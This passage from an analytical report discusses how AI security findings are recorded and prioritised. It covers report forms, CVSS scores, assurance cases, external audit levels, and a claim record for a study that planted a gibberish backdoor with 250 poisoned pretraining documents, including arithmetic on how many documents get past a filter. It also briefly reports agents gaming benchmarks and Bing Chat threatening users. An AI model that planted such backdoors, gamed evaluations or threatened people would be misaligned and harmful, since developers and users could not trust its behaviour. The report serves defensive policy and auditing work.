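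Reporters are less likely to finish a long form, so only six of up to 30 fields are required. A report can therefore lack most of the conditions in a claim record. Security researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, and their comments led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also recommends standard templates, and describes a system in which Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3". In such a system, a tag that was too broad would make companies waste time on systems that nobody had tested, and a company whose model shared the flaw might never hear about it if the tag was too narrow.

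### Severity scores

Security teams often receive more reports than they can read at once, so they sort them by severity score. In the best-known scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the score depends on how an attacker reaches a system, how difficult the attack is and how much damage it does.

A score is quick to use because it combines the conditions of an attack into one number, but a reader can't recover them from that number. Suppose a simple scheme rates ease of attack and harm from 1 to 10 and multiplies them. A jailbreak that lets anyone produce rude poems might score 9 × 2 = 18. An attack that requires a hospital model's weights but reveals patients' records might score 2 × 9 = 18. The hospital should care much more about the second attack, and protecting the weights would not prevent the first.

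Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three other schemes to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks, backdoors and model theft. The scores varied little between attacks, so they were of little help to a security team deciding which attacks to prioritize.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three AI systems proposed the scores and the researchers reviewed their reasoning. Averaging and rounding three opinions can make scores more alike. As a check, Mansour Bahar and Wazan used the same method on nine ordinary software vulnerabilities that already had official ratings. The AI ratings fully matched the official CVSS ratings for seven of the nine, but matched the ratings from another scheme, SSVC, for only one. The researchers attribute the differences mainly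 to changes since the original ratings. The vulnerabilities date from 2014 to 2019, so the AI systems may have seen some of the official ratings during training.

Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), a newsletter introducing a paper of the same name, argues more broadly against any single measure of AI security. It argues that benchmarks test narrow skills and lose their value once developers can train on the published questions. It also cites Berkeley research in which eight leading AI agent benchmarks could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing a single task. Security depends on the whole system, so a model that is good at security tasks such as finding bugs may still be insecure.

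The Berkeley result shows that people can game a score, but those benchmarks measured what agents can do, not how well they resist attackers. The institute's argument about whole systems is stronger because it would apply even to a benchmark that nobody had gamed. The institute proposes following software security, which moved from testing finished programs towards measuring how companies build them. That approach also has a weakness, since a company may review every design and still fail to stop a particular attack. A severity score can still help a team decide which report to read first, provided the team then reads the report.

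### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property, such as resistance to an attack. It breaks a general claim into narrower ones and links each to its evidence, the context in which it holds, and any known counter-argument.

For the bank's customer assistant, the claim might be that outsiders can't make it send money. The evidence might be that a filter blocked 99% of the attack phrases in a test. To connect the two, the bank would have to write down its assumption that criminals will use phrases like those in the test. A reviewer could then challenge that assumption.

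*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) works through two example assurance cases with the EU AI Act in mind. The first is for a system that translates computer code. The evidence includes tests of whether the translated program still works and a search for common weaknesses such as SQL injection. The case also records the counter-argument that attackers may find complicated inputs that the safeguards don't cover. The second case, for ordinary language, relies partly on filters for improbable text. In both, the researchers expect some attacks to succeed and want developers to revise the argument when that happens.

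The paper also shows why an assurance case needs agreed terms. It refers to "model inversions that can produce vulnerable code", which is not what model inversion usually means. It counts an accidental input as an attack if it leads to output the developer didn't intend. An auditor who assumed the usual meanings could think the case covered a privacy attack and excluded accidental inputs.

Of the practices described so far, an assurance case preserves the most information about a finding because it records the reasoning as well as the conditions. However, it takes more expertise to write and constant work to maintain. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues offer their cases as illustrations and did not test whether reading them helps auditors make better decisions. A company that writes its own case can also leave out an awkward counter-argument, so someone outside the company should check for omissions.

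### Audits with access to the system

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for their outside audits of leading AI developers:

| Level | Length | Main access | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with some filters switched off; limited internal information | Achievable, with early pilots |
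| 2 | Months | Partial access to the system's internals; test logs, incident records and staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to models, and authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management | Not yet feasible |

Such an audit can check conditions that the other practices only record. At level 2, for example, auditors would rerun some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They would also monitor some changes over time, such as a relaxed filter or a newly connected tool.

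The audit levels could easily create a new distortion, because they measure how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. In a level 3 audit, the auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. A customer who saw only "audited to level 3" in an advertisement would probably assume the safeguards were good.

The case for these audits rests mostly on comparisons with finance, aviation and other industries, because nobody has yet done the more demanding kinds. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit if companies had to commission audits. The proposal is also designed for a few leading developers. A bank that rents a model couldn't demand this kind of access, but it could read the published summary and check whether the audit covered the version it uses.

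### One finding for three readers

The 250-document study shows how some of these practices can work together. The record below adds the attack's shared name, the type of evidence and the events that should prompt an update:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack | Data poisoning that creates a backdoor ("Poison Training Data" in ATLAS) |
| Type of evidence | Research experiment; no real incident |
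| Target | Language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained by the researchers |
| Attacker access | Can place documents in the pretraining data and later get the trigger into a prompt |
| Cost | 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens; cost of getting them into a real training set unknown |
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish after a trigger |
| Success criterion | The trigger raises perplexity by more than 50 |
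| Result | Success at all four model sizes with 250 or 500 documents; failure at all four with 100 |
| Date | October 2025 |
| Not tested | Larger models; harmful behaviours planted in pretraining; survival through realistic post-training |
| Update when | Someone tests a fixed number of documents on a larger model, with a harmful behaviour or through full post-training |

The study's fine-tuning experiments need a separate record.

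Most readers don't need the whole table. A journalist could write, "Researchers made AI language models produce gibberish in response to a secret phrase by planting 250 documents in their training data, though the models were much smaller than those behind leading chatbots." This omits the parameter counts and the success criterion, but a reader would not conclude that ChatGPT had been poisoned.

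For a regulator deciding what to ask of developers, the most important point is that a tiny share of poisoned data was enough to create a backdoor: "Developers should not assume that a very small proportion of poisoned pretraining data is harmless, because 250 documents created a backdoor in test models of every size up to 13 billion parameters, although the study did not establish whether it would survive the rest of a commercial model's training." This sentence supports a requirement to check training data, but not a claim that existing commercial models contain backdoors.

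Auditors need to know which evidence would be useless. The poisoned models behaved normally until the trigger appeared, so good results on ordinary tests do not show that a model is free of such a backdoor. An auditor can instead ask how the developer keeps outsiders' harmful documents out of the pretraining data and how it looks for triggers it doesn't already know.

The auditor could test the first part of the answer by adding harmless marked documents to the incoming data and counting how many reach the training set. If the developer's filter removed 60% of poisoned documents, 100 of an attacker's 250 would get through, and the attack failed with 100 documents in the study. An attacker could still get 250 through by planting 625, so the study's result at 100 would be a poor reason to pass the filter.

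### When a rough warning is good enough

Some researchers worry that demands for precise evidence delay action. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to measure or have no precedent. For example, the space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Companies also control much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research to postpone regulation.

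A claim record could be misused in the same way. A leading developer could answer every warning about poisoning by pointing out that nobody has tested the 250-document result above 13 billion parameters, even though the developer is one of the few organisations that could afford the test.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

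Casper and colleagues' opponents are sometimes close to this position. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, whose call for evidence-based policy they criticise, ask for a high standard of evidence specifically for "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues are less persuasive on costs. They call the risk that some companies will do unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside the possible harms of AI, but don't estimate what the paperwork would cost.

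Waiting for complete evidence can be dangerous, but a report can state a finding's test conditions without waiting. Writing "not tested above 13 billion parameters" takes a minute, while running the test might take months. A regulator can require developers to check their training data before that test is done.

A rough warning is good enough when the missing details wouldn't change what its reader should do now. This is most likely when the response is cheap and easy to reverse. Suppose a bank hears that hidden text made another bank's assistant send money, but doesn't know which model was involved or how the text was worded. Turning off its own assistant's payments for a week would cost £5,000. If there were a 2% chance of an attack that week and the attack would cost £1 million, the expected loss from leaving payments on would be £20,000. The bank should turn them off, and the same would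 be true for any chance of an attack above 0.5%.

The same warning would be a poor reason to spend £2 million on permanently changing supplier, because the new supplier's model might be just as vulnerable. A court judgment or a product ban also needs the full record, since it may be hard to reverse and the right decision could depend on conditions missing from the warning.

Even a rough warning should identify the attacker and what they can reach. If the bank heard only that someone had "jailbroken" an assistant, it might start filtering its customers' messages and leave payments enabled. The warning also needs a date by which its author will update or withdraw it. Cunningham and Dotter note that MITRE has begun publishing rapid response reports on AI security incidents. These reports could supply the missing details while organisations are still deciding what to do.
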